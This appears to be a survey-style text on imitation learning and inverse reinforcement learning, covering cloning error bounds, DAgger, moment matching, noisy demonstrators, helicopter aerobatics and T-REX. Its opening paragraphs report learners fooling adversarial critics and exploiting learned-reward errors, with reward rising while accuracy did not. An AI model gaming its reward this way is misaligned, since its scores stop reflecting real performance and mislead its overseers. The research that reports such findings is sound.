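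A critic refitted only on recent answers can forget how to spot the learner's earlier tricks, and Cai and colleagues found that their learner cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic. They therefore took half of the critic's training examples from a store of all the learner's past answers. Without the store, accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the same as after SFT. Removing the tie option alone lowered it to 38.6 percent, and judging answers singly instead of in pairs lowered it to 36.9 percent. Even with all these measures, the rewards of the critic and the learner oscillated during training on poetry.

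In R-AIRL, the number of scored tokens matters most. Rewarding every token gives the policy more errors to exploit. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in school mathematics was 85.8 percent when the classifier scored only the last token and 38.4 percent when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues also found that the learned reward rose on MMLU-Pro but accuracy did not. They keep a store of past solutions, update the classifier three times for each policy update, and limit the size of each reward, though varying that limit made little consistent difference. The corrupted solutions made the reward follow correctness more closely and formatting less, but barely changed the trained model's accuracy.

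During training, both papers on reasoning also tested saved versions of the model on separate questions and kept the best one. In mathematics, this meant that true answers determined when to stop, a safeguard that the methods' intended users may lack. For tasks with no verifier, PARED's experiment suggests checking how often the classifier ranks an expert's response above the learner's, which requires only expert demonstrations left out of training. A rate close to half means that the classifier can no longer tell them apart. With the frozen classifier, the rate fell to about 8 percent, so the learner's overlong responses earned higher rewards than nearly everything the expert had written.

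## When inferring a reward works better than copying actions

Behavioural cloning needs only recordings and ordinary supervised learning. Most of the reward-based methods described so far also need an environment, or a model of one, in which the learner can plan or practise. The classic argument for this extra effort is that a copying error can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and so is likely to make another error.

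### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a task lasts H steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. This is because the chances of a first mistake at each step add up to at most Hε, and a first mistake can add at most H to the total penalty. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the bound in a follow-up, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

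If each mistake affected only one step, a learner with an error rate of 0.01 would lose an average of 1 step out of 100. The quadratic bound is 100 steps, the largest loss possible. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that reaches this bound, a path along a cliff with no way back up. A learner that always steps off the cliff at the first step, but agrees with the expert everywhere else on the path, is wrong in one of the expert's 100 states and loses all 100 steps. If the learner had a 1 percent chance of stepping off at every step, it would fall in 63 percent of episodes and lose an average of 37 steps per episode.

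Errors can also accumulate when they are reversible. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and an error persists until another error cancels it. If the program is wrong 1 percent of the time when it sees the correct previous item, it gets about 29 items wrong in a sequence of 100 when it relies on its own predictions.

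### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.
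5. After enough rounds, return the policy that does best in a validation test.

The extra cost of the final policy is at most uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uH.

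On the toy road, without discounting, u is 10.5. A driver who fails to pull out gets −10 for a collision instead of 0.5 for the left lane, and the next step is in the right lane either way. One mistake in every hundred steps therefore reduces the total reward by at most 10.5 per hundred steps, however long the drive is. If a collision wrecked the car, u would grow with the length of the drive and the bound would be quadratic again.

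Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods, but one trains a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for long tasks, and the other uses a random mixture of policies, some of which may be bad. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier approaches at steering in a racing game, where it learned from a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where it learned from a planning program.

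DAgger requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and a person may find it hard to say how they would steer while a program is driving. More answers may not help if the learner combines them badly. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that swerved around trees on either side. A learner that copied the average action flew straight into the first tree, and so did DAgger, which also aimed for the average. When they replaced the average with a measure of whether the drone swerved either way, the drone got through.

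### Practising with a reward instead

An IRL learner also visits its own states, but it evaluates them with a learned reward instead of querying the expert. In the cliff example, a reward for staying on the path distinguishes the fallen learner from the expert at almost every step, although their actions differ in only one of the expert's states. If the learner's and expert's rewards differ by at most ε per step under every reward function considered, their returns over H steps differ by at most Hε. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.01, the learner's return is at most 1 below the expert's.

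Swamy and colleagues place these approaches in one framework, which they call moment matching. A moment is the average of some function of the states and actions, such as one of Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. The learner tries to match the expert on every moment in a set, and an imagined opponent picks the moment on which the learner and expert differ most.

| What the learner matches | Expert available during training | Practice in the environment | Largest loss, up to a constant factor |
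|---|---|---|---|
| Action values in the expert's recorded states | no | no | H²ε |
| Action values in the learner's own states | yes | yes | uHε |
| Rewards over whole episodes | no | yes | Hε |

Behavioural cloning is in the first row, DAgger in the second, and feature matching, maximum entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning in the third. The first two rows correspond to two ways of writing the same loss:

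loss = Σ over the expert's states of [Q^π(s, expert's action) − Q^π(s, learner's action)]

loss = Σ over the learner's states of [Q^E(s, expert's action) − Q^E(s, learner's action)]

Both sums are averages over episodes. Q^π is the return if the learner continues after the action, and Q^E is the return if the expert does. The first formula needs no new states, but a wrong action can lower the return by up to H because the learner may never recover from it. In the second, a wrong action lowers the return by at most u because the expert can recover.

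The table may make reward matching look better than it is, because ε measures a different error in each row. The learner that always steps off the cliff has an ε of 0.01 when ε measures errors in its actions, but close to 1 when ε measures errors in its rewards. If there is a cliff beside every step, any learner has to keep its mistakes to about one in 5,000 steps to lose only 1 in 100 steps. Practice shows the learner that falling loses reward, but it still has to learn to avoid falling. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that when mistakes are irreversible, neither practice nor an expert the learner can consult removes this difficulty.

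### Can cloning avoid the problem?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of cloning's apparent disadvantage comes from how earlier papers analysed it. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Language-model pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both use this loss, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

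Suppose the learner chooses among |Π| policies and has n recorded episodes from a deterministic expert, and let M be the largest total reward an episode can give. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8M log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The number of recordings needed does not depend on how many steps each one lasts. For example, a learner that must pick one of two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 possible policies. To keep its loss below 10 percent of M with 95 percent confidence, it needs 850 recordings, whether each lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

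The proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The loss is at most M times that probability, which the recordings bound directly. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step, then multiplies by H to account for the consequences of each error.

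Ross and Bagnell's theorem is still correct, because it bounds the harm that a given error rate can do. The learner that always steps off the cliff reaches the quadratic bound, but it disagrees with every recording at the first step. A learner that could choose the expert's policy instead would do so after a single recording.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The expert's policy is among the policies that the learner can choose.
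- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so log |Π| does not grow with the length of the task. If it learns a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H and so does the bound.
- The total reward has a fixed limit, M. If every step can earn up to 1, M equals H and the loss grows linearly with H, as it does for DAgger when u is small.
- The expert is deterministic. With an expert who chooses at random, the loss shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. In the worst case, a learner that can earn up to 1 at every step then needs a number of recordings proportional to H², although a number proportional to H is enough if no single action changes the return by much.

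Foster and colleagues also describe an environment with two states and two actions where every algorithm, including those that can query the expert, has a loss of at least order H/n. Mistakes in this environment are easy to recover from, as in the tasks DAgger was designed for, so even in such tasks DAgger has no general advantage when the four conditions hold. It can still do better when each step has its own policy, because u then replaces M in the bound.

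They also construct tasks where querying helps for other reasons. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. A cloning program has to learn the rule, while DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes. In another task, visiting a state the expert avoids reveals which of two policies the expert follows. A learner that deliberately explores can go there, but neither cloning nor DAgger does. Foster and colleagues admit these examples are somewhat contrived.

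They varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The clone's loss barely changed with length in the walking task and fell slightly in the game. It grew with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, and grew a little in a driving task. They attribute this growth to the more complex policy that a longer task requires, and the weights of the expert's network, a rough measure of its complexity, did increase with length. The experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the first condition held by design. The experiments support the theorem when its conditions hold, but they don't show how often a person's behaviour meets those conditions.

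If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the result depends on how closely the best available policy fits the expert's. With a fixed error rate per step, the loss from simple cloning can again grow with H. Foster and colleagues remove this growth only under a stricter measure of fit, which compares the probabilities of whole episodes. Under that measure, small errors at every step add up, and the error is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any action the expert takes.

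IRL's guarantees were weaker before Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved their 1/n rate. The earlier error bounds also grew with the square of the horizon, even though IRL has access to the environment and cloning does not. The new bounds are independent of the horizon only in favourable cases. The 1/n rate holds even when no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, although the error is then measured against the best policy in the class.

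### What practice costs

Most IRL methods need somewhere to practise, and they also have to solve a reinforcement learning problem many times. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree in which the expert always takes the rightmost branch. With three branches at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion complete paths. A learner that matches rewards over whole episodes has to search among these paths, while a learner that copies the expert's actions makes 20 separate choices among three branches.

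Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that standard IRL can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon. They found this strange, because imitating an expert should be easier than solving a task from scratch. To avoid the exponential growth, they start practice episodes from states in the expert's recordings. In a maze, for example, a learner that starts near the exit can find the way out quickly and then start further back.

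One version works backwards from the last step. It starts from the expert's states at that step and learns the best final action. It then moves back a step and learns an action that works well with the policy already chosen for the remaining step, and so on. The number of interactions for each step grows with H³ and the square of the number of actions, but not exponentially. A second version starts at random times and learns a single policy for all steps.

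Both versions train on the expert's states, so their loss is again quadratic in the worst case. They can still do better than cloning because each practice episode runs to its end, which lets the learner see what an action leads to. In an example with three rows, the expert stays in the middle row, and the learner loses reward if it enters the bottom one. The learner's policy for the second step moves down 10 percent of the time, and its later policies go straight. A clone goes straight at the first step, as the expert did, and loses about 10 over 100 steps. With the reset method, the learner learns to move up first, so a move down at the second step only returns it to the middle row and it loses nothing.

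FILTER, a combined method, starts some practice episodes from the expert's states and the rest from the usual starting point. Its guarantee is the smaller of two bounds, one quadratic in H and one linear, each with its own training error. Swamy and colleagues tested it on three simulated robot tasks and two mazes. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the robot tasks, so they made these harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found good policies with much less practice than a strong standard IRL method. Starting half of the episodes from expert states worked best on the robot tasks, while starting all of them there worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

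Resets require a simulator that can start from any state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls them impractical for many real-world applications, such as robotics. It proposes keeping the learner near the expert's states by using methods from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience and uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of each expert state. This also reduces the exploration needed, and the paper reports much faster learning on simulated robots.

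Another substitute is to use a cloned policy to bring the learner to a useful starting state. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tested this on simulated robots. On the humanoid, where cloning performed poorly, the modified starting states had no visible benefit. This substitute therefore seems to need a cloned policy that can already reach many of the expert's states.

### Which conditions favour which method

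Cloning is the natural first choice when recordings are plentiful, the learner can represent the expert's policy and the environment will stay the same. Swamy and colleagues had to make some of their robot tasks harder, and those tasks are good evidence for this. Even then, practice can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In their 2021 experiments with a simulated running robot, cloning eventually matched the expert, but a reward-matching method learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations.

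Practice is particularly useful when the learner can recover from its mistakes but the recordings don't show how. If a person can supply the missing advice, the learner can use DAgger and doesn't need to infer a reward. Otherwise, it needs a reward to measure whether it is recovering.

Using a reward also has an advantage when the policy class is limited. Suppose a driver on the toy road cannot detect slow cars, so it must follow the same rule whether or not one is ahead. The expert pulls out in a tenth of its right-lane steps, so a clone trained with the logarithmic loss pulls out at random with probability 0.1. Its value on a clear right lane is 2.83. With the true reward, the best rule for this driver is to change lanes at every step, which avoids every collision and has a value of 7.63.

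The inferred reward has to give enough weight to collisions for this to work. If the learner only tries to match the expert's totals for the two lanes and collisions, never pulling out looks better than changing lanes at every step, because its totals differ from the expert's by 1.05 rather than 5.65.

IRL needs fewer demonstrations than copying when the reward is much simpler than the policy. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, copying needed far more demonstrations than IRL. If a clone treats each of the 16,384 cells separately, Foster and colleagues' bound requires about 1.8 million recordings to guarantee a loss below 10 percent of M. An IRL learner considers only policies that are optimal for some setting of 64 reward weights. It has to work out which policies are optimal, so IRL saves data only if the learner knows the transitions or can practise.

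A method that keeps a reward also works better when the transitions change, as in the heavy rain on the toy road. It can even learn a shared reward from recordings of people who pursue the same goal in different environments, where the right actions may differ. Swamy and colleagues doubt that methods such as IQ-Learn, which derive the reward from action values, would do this consistently. Action values depend on the transitions, so the program has to learn how each environment works before it can separate the reward from the action values, and errors in that step end up in the reward.

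## Demonstrations with random mistakes or mixed skill

People with the same goal also differ in how well they pursue it, and even a skilled person makes mistakes. Researchers use the word "noise" for at least four different flaws in a record:

- Recording error: the driver did one thing and the sensors registered another.
- Slips: the driver usually takes the better action but sometimes, unpredictably, takes a worse one.
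- Limited skill: the driver can't do better, so the same shortfall appears in one recording after another.
- Mixed demonstrators: the record combines people of different ability.

| Flaw | Feature matching | Margin methods | Maximum entropy IRL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error | averages out for some features but not others | may find no reward that fits | mistakes it for careless choices | blurs the link between state and action |
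| Slips | reproduces their cost | must allow violations | fits them if costly slips are rarer | copies them, unless it always picks the commonest action |
| Limited skill | reproduces the shortfall | treats the habit as optimal | treats the habit as a preference | copies the habit |
| Mixed demonstrators | matches the average demonstrator | meets contradictory choices | fits one intermediate level of care | averages the policies |

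Recording errors average out for some features but not others. If a car travels at 10 metres per second and two readings give 9 and 11, their average is right, but the average squared speed is 101 instead of 100. Recording errors can also shrink the reward differences that maximum entropy IRL infers. Suppose a driver takes the better of two routes nine times in ten, and one log entry in ten names the wrong route. The better route then appears in 82 percent of entries, and the inferred difference in reward between the routes falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

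### Two drivers and two routes

Suppose drivers A and B choose between two routes, one of which is better for both. A takes the worse route on 20 percent of days and B on 40 percent. With a rationality parameter β of 1, A's choices imply a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39, between the routes, and B's imply a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Pooling equal numbers of days from both drivers gives 70 percent for the better route and a gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85, which doesn't match either driver's choices.

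A clone of the pooled record takes the worse route on 30 percent of days, so it does worse than the better driver. A learner that takes the best route under the inferred reward outperforms both drivers, because pooling has not changed which route is better. But the size of the gap in inferred reward between the routes matters when the learner has to weigh it against something else. If a toll lowers the better route's reward by one unit, the learner still takes that route when the gap is 1.39 but switches to the other when the gap is 0.85.

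A single reward explains both drivers if each has its own β. With a gap of 1, the β values are 1.39 and 0.41. A different gap would rescale both values but leave their ratio at about 3.4.

A third driver might take the worse route every day, perhaps because of an old map. With ten days of driving from each person, the best fit now makes the second route better, gives the third driver an infinite β and treats the other two as choosing at random. The third driver can have a high β despite being wrong because β measures only how consistently someone chooses. The record is about 120 times as likely under this explanation as under the best one in which the first route is better. With twenty days each, the ratio is about 15,000, so more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

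*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often. It constructs datasets in which some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. On these datasets, maximum entropy IRL with a separate β for each demonstrator still infers a reward under which the truly optimal policy is suboptimal by a fixed amount.

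### Estimating who is skilled, and where

A demonstrator may be good at one part of a task and poor at another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model this with an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1 for each person in each state. When the actions are discrete, the demonstrator's policy is a blend of the best policy π* and a uniformly random choice among the A actions:

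π(a|s) = ρ π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/A

The ILEED method describes each state by the skills it requires and each demonstrator by their ability at those skills. Together, these descriptions determine ρ. The method fits the descriptions and the best policy at the same time by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions.

In an example from the ILEED paper, the best policy in one state chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first demonstrator follows it exactly. The second has an expertise of 1/7 there and chooses with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but is better than the first in another state. Cloning averages the two and gets 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. ILEED recovers the best policy in both states because differences in expertise explain the combined demonstrations better than a single averaged policy does.

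Demonstrations in a single state are not enough to determine both the best policy and each demonstrator's expertise. The choices of the first two drivers above fit a best policy that takes the first route every day, with expertise levels of 0.6 and 0.2. They fit equally well a best policy that takes that route on 80 percent of days, with levels of 1 and 1/3. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can disappear if different states require overlapping skills, but the proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each state requires.

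"Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" tested its method, ILEED, on three grid tasks in a row, with three simulated demonstrators who were each expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44, a policy trained by behavioural cloning scored 0.10, and ILEED scored 0.70. Without the demonstrators' identities, ILEED also scored 0.10. When all three demonstrators were expert at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94.

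One test of ILEED used chess endgames from about 10 million online games, with the human players divided into five groups by rating. ILEED wasn't given the ratings, but its estimates of expertise ranked the groups correctly, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. The chess policy it learned was poor, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for behavioral cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

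ILEED assumes that poor demonstrators err at random. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow a second kind of error, in which demonstrator i pursues a distorted reward:

r_i(s, a) = (θ + ε_i)·φ(s, a)

θ contains the shared reward weights, and ε_i is the demonstrator's personal distortion. Each demonstrator also has a separate β. The method, IRLEED, adjusts ε_i until the model matches that person's feature totals, and adjusts θ using everyone's totals, giving more weight to demonstrators with a higher β. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if each demonstrator supplies the same number of recordings, ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the pooled data achieves exactly the demonstrators' average return.

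IRLEED has no comparable guarantee, because many combinations of shared reward and personal distortion fit equally well. The program could even set the shared reward to zero and attribute all behaviour to personal distortions. The practical version therefore penalises large distortions. In the example of the three drivers, only this penalty determines whether the method attributes a distorted reward to the third driver or to the other two.

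In 121 kinds of simulated grid dataset, each with five demonstrators, IRLEED improved on maximum entropy IRL by 30.3 percent on average. The improvement was largest when demonstrators chose consistently but had inaccurate rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani also compared IRLEED with ILEED and IQ-Learn on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. None of the three methods interacted with the game during training. The scores are fractions of the best demonstrator's return.

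| Simulated demonstrators | Best demonstrator's return | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and biased | 171 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Random only | 213 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 166 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 277 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED outperformed the best demonstrator in all three flawed datasets, but it still performed worse than it did with clean data. Its 1.34 in the first row corresponds to a return of about 229, compared with about 271 from clean data. The simulated demonstrators also made mistakes much like those IRLEED's model assumes. They added a random distortion to the correct values, chose at random, or did both.

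Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested IRLEED on the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert, combining a simulated expert's play with recordings of people. The people were skilled, but the recordings were flawed because they came from browser screenshots with different colours and timing. Learners trained only on these recordings did badly, but adding them to the simulated data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in one game and from 8,049 to 9,336 in the other. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they mixed one run each from a good, a mediocre and a very poor policy. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than IQ-Learn did, but less than it learned from the good run alone.

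ILEED and IRLEED need labels showing who produced each recording, but not ratings of anyone's skill. Other methods use confidence scores for the demonstrations, and Beliaev and Pedarsani include work by Wu and co-authors (2019) and Zhang and co-authors (2021) in this group. In the simplest version, the score multiplies a recording's influence on training. If the better of the first two drivers gets three times the other's weight, the better route appears 75 percent of the time in the combined record, and the inferred gap rises from 0.85 to 1.10. Someone who knows that the map is old can also exclude the third driver's recordings by giving them a score of zero. But somebody has to judge the recordings, and a wrong score distorts the reward.

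### Good turns on a poor route

A driver may take every corner perfectly and still choose a poor route across town. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, designed a method for such demonstrations. Like maximum entropy IRL, it makes paths more probable as their reward rises, but it compares the recorded path only with small variations of that path. The approximate log-likelihood is

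½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − a constant

where g is the slope of the total reward as the actions change slightly, and H is its curvature. The formula favours rewards under which the demonstration lies on a sharp peak. With one action and a curvature of −4, the first two terms add up to 0.69 if the slope is zero and 0.19 if the slope is 2. A higher peak elsewhere has no effect, so the learner doesn't have to explain why the driver ignored a better route.

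Levine and Koltun tested whether a learner could infer a reward from paths that no small change could improve. In a simulated navigation task with one rewarding area and four areas to avoid, they gave the learner up to 64 such paths, then scored the inferred reward on the best overall routes from new starting points. Their method learned to navigate correctly, but maximum entropy IRL did not, however many examples it had. Part of its error came from dividing the continuous space into a grid.

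They also recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles, with sixteen 13-second examples. For an aggressive style, the learned driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour and the person 158.2. The speeds matched less closely for tailgating, where the learned driver averaged 97.5 kilometres per hour and the person 115.3, though both spent most of their time close behind other cars.

The method requires known, deterministic dynamics and features that change smoothly with the car's position and controls, but it doesn't need skill ratings or the demonstrators' identities. It would work poorly on the toy road, because a collision there changes the reward abruptly. It also discards useful evidence when the demonstrator did choose the best route.

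### The flight the pilot meant to fly

The best-known success with imperfect demonstrations came from helicopter aerobatics. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's flights to find a dynamics model and a reward, and their radio-controlled helicopter flew four aerobatic manoeuvres by itself. For harder manoeuvres, the pilot could rarely fly the intended path exactly, and the path was hard to write down. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), Coates, Abbeel and Ng therefore inferred it from several imperfect attempts.

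Averaging the attempts moment by moment doesn't work. If the helicopter is upside down after 1.0 seconds in one flight and after 1.4 seconds in another, an average at 1.2 seconds combines different parts of the flip. The averaged path may also be one that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues instead treated each flight as a distorted observation of one hidden path:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

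The intended path has to obey an approximate model of how the helicopter moves. The program alternates between two steps:

1. With the matching of moments fixed, estimate the intended path and the typical size of each kind of error.
2. With the path fixed, match each flight to it again, letting every recorded step advance one, two or three steps along the path.

The method relies on the pilot making different mistakes in different flights. If five flights each miss the intended position by about a metre in unrelated directions, their average misses by about 0.45 metres, but if all five are a metre too far left, so is their average. Coates and colleagues therefore added the pilot's advice as extra evidence, for example that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

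Aligning the flights also improved the dynamics model. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that the general model misjudged vertical acceleration by up to 3g in some manoeuvres, largely because it left out the air moving around the helicopter. Once they knew which moments corresponded across flights, they could fit a separate correction for each part of a manoeuvre.

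Their full procedure starts with 20 minutes of flying to build the general model. The pilot then demonstrates the manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the best flights, typically five. They choose a reward that penalises departures from the inferred path, and a controller replans the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second. If the helicopter flies poorly, the researchers use data from that flight to improve the dynamics model.

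They could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour. The helicopter flew continuous flips and rolls, loops, landings without engine power and complete airshows. It also flew "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips in place.

According to the 2008 abstract, the autonomous flights beat the pilot's demonstrations "in all cases", but according to the same paper's introduction and the 2010 article, they were equal to the pilot's and often better. Either way, this is strong evidence that a learner can equal or improve on imperfect demonstrations in a real machine. The alignment method wasn't solely responsible, because the researchers also selected the better flights, used the pilot's advice, improved the dynamics model and controlled the helicopter with a fast computer. The method also infers a path for one manoeuvre, not a reward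 that explains what makes a manoeuvre good.

### Measurement errors near a limit

Small recording errors can lead a learner to make large mistakes when a hard limit constrains the demonstrator. Suppose a driver wants to go faster but keeps to a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour, and the sensor reads 99.6. A learner may conclude that the driver could have gone faster but didn't want to. It would then drive at about 99.6 on a road with a limit of 130.

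Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, study this problem for systems with known dynamics and limits. A standard method assigns each limit a number measuring how strongly it restrains the demonstrator, and sets that number to zero unless the recorded demonstration lies exactly on the limit. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the probability of an exact match is zero. In that case, the method ignores every limit and attributes all the restraint to the demonstrator's preferences.

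Their remedy replaces each limit with a penalty for exceeding it. They prove that this leaves the estimated preferences unchanged when the measurements are perfect. For noisy measurements, they approximate the penalty to avoid a strict division between limits that matter and limits that don't. In three simulated systems, this worked better than the usual ways of relaxing the method. Some error remains, because least-squares estimates are generally biased when the states and actions contain measurement errors. The bias matters little if those errors are small.

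### How much the quality of robot demonstrations matters

Robomimic, a 2021 collection of robot demonstrations by Mandlekar and colleagues, can be used to compare good and bad data. In one task, a robot arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators each gave 50 demonstrations. Beliaev and colleagues report success rates for ILEED and for cloning with a network that has a memory of earlier steps, after training on different combinations of these demonstrations.

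| Operators | Demonstrations | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 100 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All | 300 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

The clone did better when trained on a hundred demonstrations from the better operators than on two hundred from the others. But adding the worse operators' data to the better operators' raised its success rate from 66.0 to 73.3 percent. In Hopper, by contrast, training on the good run alone worked better than training on the mixture. The results probably differ because the worse operators still showed the robot roughly how to do the task, whereas the poorest Hopper policy had barely learned to move.

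The benefit of estimating expertise is less clear. ILEED's advantage was about 7 or 8 points when both operators came from the same group, 3 or 4 points when two groups were mixed, and zero with all six operators. A method that exploits differences in skill should gain most where those differences are greatest, so something else may explain part of ILEED's advantage. Some of the pattern may also be chance, since each result comes from only three training runs and standard deviations were as high as 6.8 points.

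## Learning to do better than the demonstrator

Methods that estimate skill, such as ILEED, can outperform demonstrators whose mistakes are random. But a learner with only the recordings can't identify a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time. Any consistent behaviour is optimal under some reward, so the learner can't tell a poor driver from one who wants to drive that way.

To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs information beyond the demonstrations themselves. MWAL used knowledge of whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, which was enough to avoid collisions even after watching an expert who tried to cause them. Someone can also rank the demonstrations, label some of them as failures, or state how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance.

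### Learning from a ranking

People can often judge a performance that they couldn't give themselves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such judgements in a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). It takes a list of demonstrations from worst to best and trains a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. Training reduces

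loss = −Σ log [ e^R(better) / (e^R(better) + e^R(worse)) ]

where the sum runs over pairs of demonstrations and R is the total learned reward of a demonstration. The fraction is the two-route formula with β = 1, applied to a judge who chooses between two demonstrations instead of a driver who chooses between two routes.

Fitting the reward is an ordinary classification problem, so this step doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or an environment. Standard reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward. Most earlier IRL methods fit a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. T-REX requires only that the reward rise from worse demonstrations to better ones, so a policy that goes further in the same direction can score higher than any of them.

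The ranking doesn't guarantee that the direction is right. Suppose two features, speed and crashes, describe each drive, and a judge who wants speed without crashes ranks a drive at (0.5, 0.2) above one at (0.2, 0.3). The judge would prefer a policy at (0.9, 0) to both. The ranking requires only that 0.3w₁ > 0.1w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the reward weights on speed and crashes. Weights of (1, −1) satisfy this, but so do weights of (1, 2.5), which reward crashing. With the second set, the two drives score 1.00 and 0.95, and the better policy scores only 0.90.

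The loss makes this mistake unlikely, because it falls as the gap in reward between the two drives widens. It is 0.51 for weights of (1, −1) and 0.67 for (1, 2.5). Among weight vectors of a given length, the best one is proportional to (0.3, −0.1), the difference between the drives, and it penalises crashes. But if the faster driver also crashed more, and the judge ranked (0.5, 0.3) above (0.2, 0.2), the same rule would give weights proportional to (0.3, 0.1). T-REX would then assign a higher reward to a fast driver who crashes than to an equally fast one who doesn't. A third drive could correct this. If the judge ranks (0.5, 0.4) below (0.5, 0.3), w₂ must be negative, because those two drives differ only in crashes.

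Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Suppose that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, that the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1, and that it is wrong by at most e in any state. The learner does better than the demonstrator if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > D + 2e/(1 − γ)

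where D is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the best one. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the last term is 1, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best return by more than 1. A poor demonstrator therefore makes the condition easier to meet. Nobody can check it in advance, because e and D both depend on the true reward.

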